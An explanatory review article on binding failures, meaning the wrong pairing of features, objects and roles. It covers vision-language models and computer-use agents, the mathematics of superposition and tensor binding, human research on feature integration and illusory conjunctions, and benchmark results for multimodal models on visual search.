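# Relational binding failures in multimodal agents and their consequences for safe autonomous action

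## What it means to bind attributes and relations

In the study of perception and neural networks, binding means representing which features belong to the same object and which object fills which role in a relation. Someone who looks at a red cup and a blue bowl knows that red, blue, a cup and a bowl are present, and also that the red belongs to the cup. A system that recognises all four but reports a blue cup has made a binding error, which means it has wrongly paired features, objects or roles that it recognised correctly one by one.

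Such errors used to matter mainly for picture captions, but they matter more now that AI systems act on what an image shows. A computer-use agent operates software by reading screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Both usually build on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text or actions. An agent that pays the wrong bill or lifts the wrong cup may well have recognised every object but matched an attribute or relation to the wrong one.

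### From pixels to tokens to actions

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a VLM into three main parts: a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's output. Typically, the encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models, then uses attention to update each patch's vector with a sum of the others, weighted by relevance. The resulting vectors are the visual tokens.

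*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a grid of 64 × 64 patches, 4,096 in all. Averaging neighbouring patches reduces the grid to 16 × 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens, each starting from a square 56 pixels wide. In a screenshot shrunk to 896 × 896 pixels, one such square can easily contain a button and part of the label next to it. Other models compress less. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small network merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token, and the number of tokens varies with the size of the image.

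A projection then converts the visual tokens to the format of the language model's word vectors, and the two are joined in a single sequence. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the simplest arrangement, in which all the image tokens come before all the text tokens. The model then predicts one token after another, as any language model does. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) states that the developers leave visual tokens out of the score used to train the model, so it learns to produce text, not images.

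A contrastive model such as OpenAI's CLIP instead has one encoder for images and one for text, each of which outputs a single vector. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Given a batch of N images with their N captions, training raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) of the N correct pairs and lowers it for the N² − N incorrect ones. CLIP therefore scores how well a caption fits an image but doesn't generate text. The score can reflect only the information about the scene that fits into the single image vector.

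The two designs are easy to confuse because many VLMs reuse CLIP's image encoder. The model in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, for example, joins a CLIP encoder to a version of Meta's LLaMA. But it passes the patch vectors to the language model, whereas CLIP's training compares only the summary vector with the caption. A failure of CLIP's caption score is therefore weak evidence about a VLM built on the same encoder.

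To act, a computer-use agent needs a location as well as a plan. Many models write the location as x and y coordinates in ordinary text, a format that *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) calls pointing-via-text. A separate program moves the pointer there, clicks, and returns a new screenshot to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. A VLA runs a similar loop with a camera. It outputs a movement command, such as a shift of the gripper and an instruction to close it. Some designs encode this command as tokens, and others compute it with an added network. In either loop, the pairing has to be right before the command leaves the model; the clicking program, for example, will click on any coordinates it receives.

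### Attributes and roles

Attribute binding means pairing a property, such as colour, state or label, with the object that has it. When it fails, the result can be an illusory conjunction, a report of an object that combines features of two objects in the scene. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, give the example of a scene with a red circle and a green square, in which the viewer reports a red square. People also make this mistake when they have to judge a display quickly.

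Relational binding is the assignment of objects to their roles in a relation. Suppose a red cup stands on a metal tray and a blue cup on a wooden one. A model can identify all four objects and their attributes correctly and still report that the red cup is on the wooden tray.

Relational binding becomes unavoidable when a scene contains several copies of the same thing. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) lists this among the classic challenges to neural networks as "the problem of two": how to represent a little star and a big star so that both are stars and yet distinct. The stars differ in size, but software often contains buttons with the same word on them, which may differ only in their position and what they stand next to.

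### Why adding features loses the pairing

The difficulty has a simple mathematical core. Take two scenes. Scene A holds a red square and a blue circle; scene B holds a blue square and a red circle. Suppose a network has one vector for each feature, represents an object by adding the vectors of its features, and represents a scene by adding its objects. Then

(red + square) + (blue + circle) = (blue + square) + (red + circle),

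because the order of addition makes no difference. Whatever numbers the vectors contain, both scenes have the same code, and no later stage of the network can recover the difference from it. Giving colour and shape separate places in the vector does not help. If the first two positions stand for red and blue and the last two for square and circle, scene A is (1,0,1,0) + (0,1,0,1) = (1,1,1,1), and scene B is (0,1,1,0) + (1,0,0,1), which is (1,1,1,1) again. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the same loss with a red apple and a green pear. The usual name for it is the superposition catastrophe.

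Multiplying features before adding objects avoids it. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed binding two vectors by their outer product (written ⊗), a table of every number in one vector times every number in the other. Let red = (1,0), blue = (0,1), square = (1,0) and circle = (0,1), with colours as the rows of the table and shapes as its columns. For scene A,

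$$\text{red}\otimes\text{square}+\text{blue}\otimes\text{circle}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and for scene B,

$$\text{blue}\otimes\text{square}+\text{red}\otimes\text{circle}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrices differ, and a network can recover the pairing from them. Multiplying the matrix by the vector for square gives the square's colour, which is (1,0), red, in scene A and (0,1), blue, in scene B.

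The same method can represent relations if roles replace shapes. "The cup is on the plate" becomes cup ⊗ upper + plate ⊗ lower, which differs from plate ⊗ upper + cup ⊗ lower. Smolensky's earlier paper, *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, likewise treats the nouns and verb of a sentence as fillers of roles. It also gives the conditions for exact recovery, which are that each role has only one filler and that the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

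Binding with outer products produces large representations. The outer product of a vector with n numbers and a vector with m numbers has n × m numbers. With eight colours and eight shapes, a list of features needs 16 places and a table of pairs needs 64. With four attributes of eight values each, the list needs 32 places and a table of combinations needs 4,096. Binding two vectors of 1,000 numbers each takes a million numbers, and binding three takes a billion. Nesting one structure inside another multiplies the size again. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) repeats an estimate by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that a structure nested five levels deep needs about ten million units.

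More compact schemes exist, but all of them lose information. According to *Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing* (2023), every binding operation that is compatible with adding vectors is a linear transformation of the outer product, so none can retain more information than the outer product does. Circular convolution, one of the schemes that Kleyko and colleagues survey, sums the outer product along its wrapped diagonals to produce a vector of the original length. With the small vectors above, it encodes scene A as (2,0) and scene B as (0,2), which still differ, but a red square alone and a blue circle alone now have the same code, (1,0). With long random vectors, such collisions shrink to noise, which a further step must remove by finding the nearest known vector.

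Researchers describe this trade-off as one between compositional and conjunctive codes. A compositional code reuses the same feature vectors for every object that has those features. A conjunctive code gives each combination of features its own pattern, as the table above does with one cell for each pair of colour and shape. Campbell and colleagues explain that a network might favour a compositional code because whatever it learns about red triangles carries over to other red things. The drawback is interference, or confusion between objects whose representations overlap because they share features.

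This argument concerns a single vector, so it does not prove that a VLM must confuse its objects. A VLM has hundreds of visual tokens, most of which can describe one place each. But attention combines tokens into a weighted sum, and if the weights spread over two objects, that sum can mix their features just as the additive code does.

Researchers can measure how much of the pairing survives in a real encoder. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates a scene's feature code, which records the features present, from its object code, which records the combinations present. Scenes A and B have the same feature code but different object codes. If the two scenes are equally likely, someone who knows all the features still lacks exactly one bit of information, which is the binding. More generally, the paper defines binding information as I(O;Z), the number of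 bits that a representation Z carries about the object code O. Subtracting I(F;Z), the bits it carries about the feature code F, leaves the part that recognition alone cannot explain.

Huang and colleagues applied this measure to DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta, using pictures of 18 coloured shapes each. They trained small networks, called probes, to work out from the encoder's output which of 64 possible objects were present. The encoder's summary token held 48.5% of the binding information, and the full set of patch tokens held 92.2%. After the subtraction for features, the figures were 42.4% and 94.1%. The summary token was therefore missing more than half of the information about pairing, but most of it was present in the patch tokens, the kind that VLMs use. Huang and colleagues point out that a model may still fail to use information that a probe can recover.

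### One screen, five errors

Suppose an accounting page shows a table with two rows, each ending in its own "Pay" button. The upper row is an invoice from Acme for $420, and the lower row is an invoice from Apex for $4,200. The user tells a computer-use agent to pay the Acme invoice. At least five things can go wrong.

The agent may misread a name, taking "Apex" for "Acme", and click the button beside the name it misread. That is a recognition error.

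It may read both names correctly, detect both buttons, and pair Acme with the button in Apex's row. That is a binding error, and a relational one, since the buttons look the same and differ only in which invoice they pay. (Had the agent reported that Acme's invoice was for $4,200, it would have been an error of attribute binding.)

A coordinate error occurs when the agent selects the correct button but clicks outside it, on blank space or on the button below. The cause can be unrelated to any confusion about invoices. *AQuaUI* (2026), which presents a method for reducing the number of visual tokens in a screenshot, describes one such cause: unless the remaining tokens keep their true positions, the model treats them as closer together than they are, which corrupts the geometry it needs for clicking.

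The instruction itself may be ambiguous. If the table contains two Acme invoices, "pay the Acme invoice" does not specify which button to press, and even perfect vision would not resolve the ambiguity.

Finally, the agent may find the right invoice and click the right button but still make an error of judgement, because the invoice is a duplicate or the company is disputing it.

The log shows the same payment to Apex whether the agent misread the name, paired it with the wrong button or clicked one row off. A correct payment is nearly as uninformative on a page this small, because an agent with no idea which button belongs to which row would still click the right one half the time. In *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) similarly complain that evaluations of multimodal models in general rely too heavily on the accuracy of final answers.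 Telling the errors apart requires a separate test for each, and their remedies also differ.

| Error | Test that isolates it | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Ask the model to copy out the supplier names | A sharper image or better text reading |
| Binding | After a correct copy, ask which button belongs to Acme; repeat with only one row visible | One row at a time, or buttons with distinct labels |
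| Coordinate | Number the buttons and ask for a number instead of a location | Better localisation, or a click through the software's own identifier for the button |
| Ambiguous instruction | Count the records that match the instruction | A question to the user |
| Judgement | Supply the correct facts as text and ask whether to pay | Clearer rules, better training or human approval |

Fixing one kind of error may not fix another. A sharper screenshot does little for an agent that can already read both names. Having the agent ask "Shall I pay Acme?" before it clicks also does little to prevent harm from a binding error, because the user agrees to the correct payment and the agent then clicks the button that pays Apex.

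Campbell and colleagues ran layered tests of this kind on pairs of coloured shapes. They asked models for a single feature of one object, for all the features in the problem, and for the relations within a pair (same or different shape, same or different colour). They then repeated the questions with each pair in a separate image. With everything in one image, OpenAI's GPT-4v named single features correctly in 95% of trials, but listed all the features correctly in only 85% and identified the relations correctly in 80%. With separate images, these figures rose to 98%, 100% and 91%. The model could usually name single features and did better when the other pairs were removed, which suggests interference between objects. However, a separate image may also give each object more visual tokens, and so a clearer view.

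Poor localisation and wrong pairing can be hard to tell apart on real screens too. Clicks scattered around the edge of the right button suggest poor localisation, while a click in the centre of the neighbouring button suggests a wrong pairing. But a model that places everything one row too low will also hit the neighbour's centre every time. Moving the two invoices to different places on the page, and asking for the button by number as well as by location, would distinguish the two errors.

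## How people bind what they see

GPT-4v described coloured shapes more accurately when it saw one pair at a time. In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed that people take in every crowded scene in roughly this way without noticing. Much of the later research on binding, including tests that researchers now give to VLMs, starts from their theory. After later experiments, researchers including Treisman had to revise the theory several times.

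### Feature integration theory

In the theory, vision first registers colour, orientation, brightness and direction of movement automatically, each separately, across the whole visual field at once. At this stage the visual system registers that red and vertical are both present, but not that the vertical thing is red. Attention then moves from one location to the next, and the features at each location combine into a single object. Researchers call this serial attention. Treisman's *Visual Coding of Features and Objects* later added a master map of locations that connects to all the feature maps, so that attending to a place on it retrieves the colour, orientation and other features found there.

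This account must also explain what happens to features outside the focus of attention, since people never see a shape without a colour. Treisman and Gelade proposed that unattended features also combine, but by a kind of guesswork based on context and past experience. For example, people are unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky. Experience does not help with coloured letters, so their features may combine at random and produce illusory conjunctions.

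A visual search experiment tested the theory. Six people looked at cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters and pressed one key if the target was there and another if it wasn't. The distractors were always brown Ts and green Xs. In conjunction search, the target was a green T, which had the same colour as the Xs and the same shape as the other Ts, so people could identify it only by the combination of colour and shape. In feature search, people looked for a blue letter or an S, which they could identify by a single feature.

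Suppose people check letters one by one, at t milliseconds each. With n letters on the card, they need n × t to confirm that the target is absent. When it is present, they can stop once they find it, which takes (n + 1)/2 × t on average. Search time should therefore rise linearly with the number of letters, half as steeply when the target is present as when it is absent. The search slope is the steepness of this line, in milliseconds per item.

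The green T behaved much as predicted. Each extra letter cost 28.7 ms when the target was present and 67.1 ms when it was absent, a ratio of 0.43. For single features the slope was only 3.1 ms when the target was present. On a card with 30 letters, the fitted lines give about 1.26 seconds to find the green T and 0.54 seconds to find a blue letter or an S. (When neither was there, the feature slope rose to 25.1 ms. Treisman and Gelade supposed that people tend to scan the card anyway if nothing stands out.)

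Two results suggest that the green T was not simply a harder target. With one letter on the card, people recognised the green T in 422 ms, slightly faster than the S (426 ms) or the blue letter (446 ms), so the difficulty appeared only when other letters were present. In another experiment, searching for a medium-sized ellipse among larger and smaller ones took longer on average than finding the green T, but search time did not rise in a straight line with the number of ellipses. Practice didn't remove the effect either. Two people completed 1,664 conjunction trials, and at the end their search times still rose in a straight line with the number of letters.

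The theory also predicts that people can know a feature is present without knowing where it is. Treisman describes an experiment in which people saw a brief display of red Os and blue Xs and had to say whether it contained an orange letter or an H and where that target was. When they placed the target more than one square from its true position, they still identified it correctly about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

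### Search slopes and Guided Search

Wolfe, Palmer and Horowitz (2010) collected a much larger set of human search data, about 112,000 trials, for *Reaction time distributions constrain models of visual search*. Palmer, Horowitz and colleagues report in *What Are the Shapes of Response Time Distributions in Visual Search?* that 28 observers each completed about 4,000 trials, with displays of 3, 6, 12 or 18 items. In the conjunction task, people looked for a red vertical bar among green vertical and red horizontal ones. Wick (2026) reports in *Do vision-language models search like humans?* that response times in these data rose by 9.2 ms per item when the target was present and 25.7 ms when it was absent.

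| Conjunction search | Target present (ms per item) | Target absent (ms per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Treisman and Gelade, green T | 28.7 | 67.1 |
| Treisman and Gelade, colours and shapes hard to tell apart | 55.1 | 92.4 |
| Treisman and Gelade, colours and shapes easy to tell apart | 20.5 | 39.5 |
| Wolfe and colleagues, red vertical bar | 9.2 | 25.7 |

The 2010 slopes are too shallow for a search that checks every item. Attention selects about 20 items a second, or one every 50 ms, though the rate varies with the task. At that rate, a slope of 25.7 ms per bar when the target was absent means that people checked only about half of the bars, as they would if they ignored all the green ones.

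In Guided Search, the model that Jeremy Wolfe, Kyle Cave and Susan Franzel proposed in 1989, early feature maps feed a priority map that guides attention. The priority map ranks locations by how much they stand out and how well they match the target's known features, and attention goes to the highest-ranked location first. A red target among green distractors ranks highest, so it seems to pop out. When the target and distractors have the same basic features, the ranking doesn't help and search is slow. Conjunction searches fall in between in speed. Later versions added other sources of guidance, such as the layout of a scene, which leads people to look for a kettle on the worktop. The model kept Treisman and Gelade's bottleneck, in which features bind into a recognisable object for only one item, or very few, at a time.

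Treisman accepted that some conjunctions of features are easy to find. In her later experiments, people found combinations of colour and size very quickly but combinations of motion and orientation slowly. She suggested that people can sometimes reject a whole group of distractors, such as everything moving left and right, without binding the features of any of them.

Researchers still dispute whether search is serial. In *Detecting conjunctions of color and form*, Pashler (1987) found that with displays of 2, 4 or 8 items, the slopes for present and absent targets were essentially the same, although item-by-item checking should make the slope for absent targets twice as steep. Wolfe and colleagues found that the distribution of response times kept its shape as displays grew, which is inconsistent with a standard model of one-by-one search. *Covert-attention shifting superseded* explains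 simple search through the limits of early vision, eye movements and people's strategies, without hidden shifts of attention. Because very different mechanisms can produce the same slope, slopes alone are weak evidence about binding, and cases where people pair features wrongly are more direct evidence.

### Illusory conjunctions

Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt published the best-known experiments on illusory conjunctions, errors in which people combine features of different objects, in 1982. In one, people saw a row of coloured letters with a black digit at each end for about 200 ms. They had to report the digits first, which forced them to spread their attention, and then any letters they had seen, with their colours. By Treisman's account, they reported an illusory conjunction on about one-third of trials, nearly as often as they reported a correct combination.

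Some of those reports could be guesses or misread colours. Prinzmetal (1981), in *Principles of feature integration in visual perception*, describes a search task that separates these from wrong pairings. When the target was a red N, for example, one kind of display contained a green N, a red X and a blue S, so that pairing the X's red with the N would produce the target. Another contained a green N, a brown X and a blue S. It had no red letter, so only a misperceived colour or shape could lead someone to report a red N. People wrongly reported the target on 35% of the displays with a red letter and on 22% of those without. Wrong pairing explains the difference of 13 percentage points. People also missed the real target about a third of the time.

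The errors extend to parts of shapes. People who looked for a dollar sign often reported one in displays that contained only S's and diagonal lines. They did so just as often when the lines were sides of triangles.

Grouping affects which features combine. Prinzmetal showed people two rows of circles for an average of about 80 ms and asked whether any circle contained a plus sign. When one circle contained a vertical line and another contained a horizontal line, people reported an illusory plus on 22% of trials if the circles were in the same row and on 15% if they were in different rows, although the distance between the lines was the same. The visual system apparently began to organise the display before it finished binding the features.

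Many researchers doubt that a lack of attention causes these errors, though few doubt that people make them. In *Illusory conjunctions*, Navon and Ehrlich (1995) pointed out that Treisman and Schmidt's divided and undivided attention conditions also differed in how long the display lasted, how soon people reported it and whether they knew where to look. *Demystifying visual awareness* attributes the errors to the complexity of the task, and notes that the experimenters adjusted the display time to a level of difficulty at which these are the most obvious mistakes.

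Henderson and McClelland (2020) make the most detailed challenge in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*. They could not produce the effect until they closely copied a design from 1989. They argue that the literature mixes two phenomena. Most reported illusory conjunctions involve items close together, and these largely reflect crowding, the difficulty of making out an object in peripheral vision when others are near it. Such errors occur even when the display stays up for 15 seconds and there is no other task. Errors between distant items are rarer and usually require a very brief display, a second task and a pattern that masks the display afterwards.

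Henderson and McClelland studied these distant errors and found that only the position of the letter being reported mattered. People gave it the wrong colour when it stood just inside one of the digits, wherever the other letter was. Feature integration theory predicts instead that features mix only when both letters lie within the attended region. Forgetting the letter's colour while reporting the digits cannot fully explain the errors. People learned only after the display whether to report the letter or the digits first, and reporting the letter first reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

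*The Eye That Binds* gives a reason to think some of the errors are real misperceptions. In that experiment, people made more pairing errors about the letter on the left, which they tended to report first and with more confidence. If they had been guessing, they should have made more errors about the letter they were less sure of.

### When binding fails in plain view

People with Balint's syndrome, which follows damage to the parietal lobes on both sides of the brain, have trouble locating objects and often see only one at a time. Stacia Friedman-Hill, Lynn Robertson and Anne Treisman (1995) studied R.M., a patient with such damage. When shown two coloured letters, he often reported one in the colour of the other, even when he could look freely for as long as ten seconds. He also could not judge where things were, on the screen or relative to each other.

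R.M.'s errors fit the theory better than errors from brief displays do. He had plenty of time and no second task, so neither a short glimpse nor an overloaded memory explains them. He could name the colours and letters but had lost their locations, which the theory says people use to tie features together. This evidence comes from a single patient, but the review *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* also links illusory conjunctions to damage in parietal regions that direct attention.

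Grouping helps these patients too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Mind in a Bind* describes a patient who could not see that a display contained two colours until lines connected the elements in pairs, one of each colour. The lines apparently helped because the patient then saw each pair as one object.

### How neurons might mark a pair

Christoph von der Malsburg suggested in 1981 that neurons mark features as belonging together by when they fire. If a scene contains a red square and a blue circle, the neurons for red and square fire together, and those for blue and circle fire together at a slightly different moment. Adding up the features active at any one moment then gives the features of a single object, so the pairing is not lost. Wolf Singer's laboratory found support for this idea in 1989. Neurons in the visual cortex of cats fired in synchrony when one long bar crossed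 the areas they responded to, but not when two bars moved in opposite directions.

Pieter Roelfsema (2023) argues that binding does not require neurons to fire in synchrony. He proposes that neurons responding to features of the attended object all fire more strongly, and that this increase spreads from one part of the object to the next. Much of the evidence comes from monkeys that trace one of two curves with their attention while keeping their eyes still. Neurons that respond to the traced curve fire more, but synchrony does not reliably differ between the two curves.

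The synchrony and firing-rate accounts differ in how many objects can be bound at once. Neurons could keep several objects apart by firing at a different time for each one. Stronger firing can separate one object from the rest, but if neurons fired more strongly for two objects, the features of those two would mix again. The firing-rate account therefore requires attention to move from one object to the next. It has better evidence than synchrony from animals while they are grouping things.

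Vincent Di Lollo (2012) argued that the binding problem is badly posed because it arose from the view that separate brain areas handle colour, shape and motion. Researchers have since found that many neurons respond to several features together. If the features were never separated, the brain does not need to recombine them. Treisman had herself noted that many single neurons respond to combinations of features, such as motion and orientation.

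Di Lollo's point weakens the idea of separate feature maps but leaves much of the binding problem unsolved. A neuron that responds to red vertical edges at one location codes a conjunction of features, and the number of neurons needed for such a code multiplies with each feature added. The brain has enough neurons to do this for a few basic features at each location, but not for every object in every possible relation to every other object.

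### Seeing how things are arranged

Relations are harder to bind than colours and shapes, partly because they involve two objects and each has to get the right role. Some of the search experiments bear on this. The digits 2 and 5 on a digital clock have the same kinds of stroke and differ only in how the strokes are arranged. Searching for a 2 among 5s takes about 90 ms per item when the 2 is absent and half that when it is present, several times as long as searching for the red vertical bar.

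Gordon Logan (1994) tested relations between separate elements by having people search for a pair such as a dash above a plus among pairs with the plus above the dash. Search times rose steeply with the number of pairs, as expected if people must attend to each pair to tell which element is on top. In Logan's account, the viewer needs attention to pick one object as the reference, to impose directions such as above and left on the space around it, and to check where the other object falls.

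Steven Franconeri and colleagues (2012) looked for these shifts of attention by having people judge the arrangement of two differently coloured objects while scalp electrodes recorded a signal that shows which side attention favours. The signal showed that attention moved to one of the objects, even though the judgement feels like taking in both at a glance. The researchers proposed that the movement itself may encode the relation. For example, if attention moves left to reach the red object, then red is on the left.

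Alban Hafri and Chaz Firestone (2021) argue that people perceive many relations quickly and automatically, much as they perceive colour. These relations include whether one thing contains, supports or fits into another, and whether two people are interacting. In earlier experiments by Hafri and colleagues, viewers could often tell who was acting on whom in a photograph shown for less than a tenth of a second.

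These findings conflict less than they seem to. Attention can move several times in a fifth of a second, so a fast judgement may still involve a shift. The findings also involve different kinds of relation. In a photograph of one person pushing another, an outstretched arm marks the pusher, and a viewer can pick up the role almost as a feature of that person's body. When a dash and a plus are stacked, neither shape indicates which is on top.

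Both sides accept that people see relations as well as objects, that seeing a relation includes knowing which object has which role, and that people see some relations very quickly. They disagree about how often people see a relation without attending to the objects one after the other. Logan's and Franconeri's results are more relevant to arbitrary arrangements of arbitrary objects, and they suggest that people usually attend to the objects in turn.

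### Why reusable features limit how much fits

*No Coincidence, George*, by Steven Frankland, Taylor Webb, Richard Lewis and Jonathan Cohen (2021), argues that serial attention follows from something useful, so it may not be a shortcoming of brains that a better design would avoid. The title refers to the psychologist George Miller, who wrote a famous paper about how few items people can keep in mind.

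The argument starts from the premise that an intelligent system has to handle new combinations. Someone who has seen red cups and blue bowls, for example, should recognise a red bowl at first sight. It is hard to dispute that this premise holds for people and for any machine that works outside a fixed set of situations.

The next premise is that a compositional code is the efficient way to generalise to new combinations of features, because a conjunctive code would have to learn about red bowls separately from red things and bowls. Real systems may mix the two codes, as brains evidently do, but a mixed system generalises to new combinations only to the extent that it reuses its features.

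The third premise is that a compositional code leads to interference when several objects are active at once. The pairing information at risk grows quickly with the number of objects. If two objects differ in both colour and shape, there are two ways to match the colours to the shapes. There are 6 ways for three objects, 24 for four and 720 for six, and in each case only one is right. In general, n objects can be matched in n! ways, so the missing information is log₂(n!) bits, which is one bit for two objects and about 9.5 for six.

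A system that relies on reusable features can therefore handle only a few objects at once without error, and has to process larger scenes in parts. Human counting fits this. According to Campbell and colleagues, people can reliably tell the number of objects at a glance only up to a limit of four to six, but they can count many more one at a time.

The argument does not predict a limit of four, or any other particular number, because the limit depends on how much the objects' representations overlap and how many errors a system can tolerate. The third premise is the easiest to attack, because a system could tag each feature with its location. Early visual cortex does roughly this, with a separate set of colour-sensitive neurons for each small part of the view. But a code that pairs colours with locations is still a conjunctive code, and it has to grow with the number of locations it covers.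 At later stages, each neuron responds to a larger part of the view, which can contain several objects. *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* describes attention as resolving the resulting confusion by restricting the area from which those neurons take their input.

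## Attribute binding in vision-language models

In 2024, Campbell and colleagues gave VLMs the kinds of search task that psychologists use to study binding in people, and argued that many of the models' failures on simple scenes come from interference between objects. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4v and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, all from 2023 or 2024. Researchers have since run similar tests on much stronger models, but the study is still the usual starting point because it went beyond object count in predicting which scenes should cause errors.

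### Search, counting and description

Each search image contained 4 to 50 distractors, and half also contained a target. In feature search, the target was a green circle among red circles. In conjunction search, it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts. The researchers measured accuracy, since models have no simple equivalent of a person's response time.

The models were perfect at feature search, however many distractors there were. In conjunction search, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and their accuracy fell substantially as the number of objects increased. Three-dimensional scenes of spheres and cubes gave the same result. The models made these errors even though the prompt told them to describe each shape before answering.

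In a counting task with 1 to 20 objects, the models were accurate up to about five objects and much less accurate beyond that. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked alike. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference, since the representations of objects with the same features overlap most. But miscounts of identical objects are not binding errors in the strict sense, because swapping the features of two identical red squares changes nothing. The pattern may also have a simpler explanation, because the prompt asked the models to describe each object before giving a total, and it is easier to keep one's place in a list when every entry is different.

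In the most direct test, Campbell and colleagues asked the models to list all the objects in scenes of 8 to 15 coloured shapes, and predicted errors from the number of feature triplets. A feature triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, because the first two are green and the last two are triangles. A model that detects both colours and both shapes but loses the pairing can easily report a yellow X, the only combination of these features missing from the scene.

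In every triplet, one object shares its colour with one of the others and its shape with the other. If no two objects are identical, the triplets can therefore be counted by multiplying, for each object, the number of others with its colour by the number of others with its shape, then adding up the results. In the example, the green triangle contributes 1 × 1 = 1 and the other two contribute nothing. Adding a green circle raises the total to 2 × 1 = 2, while adding a blue star leaves it at 1. Two scenes with four objects each can thus differ in the number of opportunities for a false combination.

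As predicted, the models made the most errors in the scenes with the most triplets. They also made more errors when there were more objects. However, the error score was the number of edits needed to turn the model's list into the correct one, so a missed or misread object raised it just as a false yellow X did. The result therefore fits the interference account but doesn't show how many errors were illusory conjunctions.

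The models also differed more than the average suggests. Claude Sonnet 3.5, for example, listed the features of the paired shapes without mistakes, while GPT-4v sometimes got them wrong.

In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast between feature and conjunction search with up to 99 distractors. The models had to say which quarter of the image contained the target, a 2 among 5s or a 5 among 2s. When the target had its own colour, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time, regardless of the number of digits. When only a combination of colour and shape identified the target, accuracy fell as the number of digits increased.

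Burden and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on a version of the task in which all the digits had the same colour. Training on a hundred examples substantially improved its performance, even on displays with more digits than any in training, though not to the level of feature search. Campbell and colleagues had argued that fine-tuning could fix binding errors only by replacing the compositional code, which would make the model generalise less well. The improvement on larger displays does not settle whether they were right, because those displays contained the same two digits rather than new combinations of features.

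### Letter search by newer models

Wick repeated the comparison in June 2026 with newer models. The target was a red T, either among black Ts (feature search) or among red Ls and black Ts (conjunction search). Displays held 4, 8, 16 or 32 letters. Every model was perfect at feature search. The table gives accuracy on conjunction search with 32 letters, where guessing would score 0.50.

| Model | Accuracy with 32 letters |
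|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.50 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, answering at once | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.98 |

The improvement from GPT-4o to the frontier models is far too large to be luck, but the remaining error rate is uncertain. Each model saw only 25 images for each combination of display size and target presence. A score of 0.98 therefore means 49 right answers out of 50, which is consistent with a true error rate from under 1% to about 10%. The two scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 differ by four images, which could easily be chance.

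Nearly all the errors were misses. GPT-4o almost never reported a target that wasn't there, so its score of 0.50 means it answered "no" to almost every display of 32 letters. This counts slightly against the binding account. The displays without a target contained many red letters and many Ts, so if features had mixed freely, the models should often have reported a red T, as people did with Prinzmetal's coloured letters. A model that cannot tell the pairings apart might also answer "no" by default, but these scores alone don't show whether the models did that or failed to find the target.

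Wick also counted reasoning tokens, the intermediate text that some models generate before they answer, as a rough counterpart of response time. The count hardly changed with the number of letters in feature search but rose with it in conjunction search, as expected if the model checks items one after another.

| Search | Extra effort per item, target present | Extra effort per item, target absent |
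|---|---|---|
| People, red vertical bar | 9.2 ms | 25.7 ms |
| GPT-5.5, red T among red Ls and black Ts | 4.98 tokens | 2.94 tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.8, same search | 0.90 tokens | 0.07 tokens |
| GPT-5.5, black T among black Ls | 3.8 tokens | 12.5 tokens |

In conjunction search, both frontier models used more tokens per item when the target was present than when it was absent, the reverse of the human order. Wick suggests that the models keep working to confirm a target they have found, but stop early when they are going to answer "no". However, when all the letters were black, GPT-5.5 followed the human order, with an even larger gap (last row of the table). The reversal therefore seems to depend on the task, and is weak evidence that models search in a fundamentally different way from people.

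A larger display also contains more small letters to make out, which could raise the token count without any search. To check this, Wick kept the layouts and colours the same but blurred the strokes that distinguish a T from an L. Both frontier models still found the target. GPT-5.5 used no more tokens on the mildly blurred images than on the sharp ones, and its token use rose only when the letters were a smear a few pixels wide. Difficulty in seeing the letters therefore does not explain most of its token use, and neither does the number of letters, since the feature displays had just as many. The control provides little evidence about Claude Opus 4.8, which generated too few tokens to show a trend.

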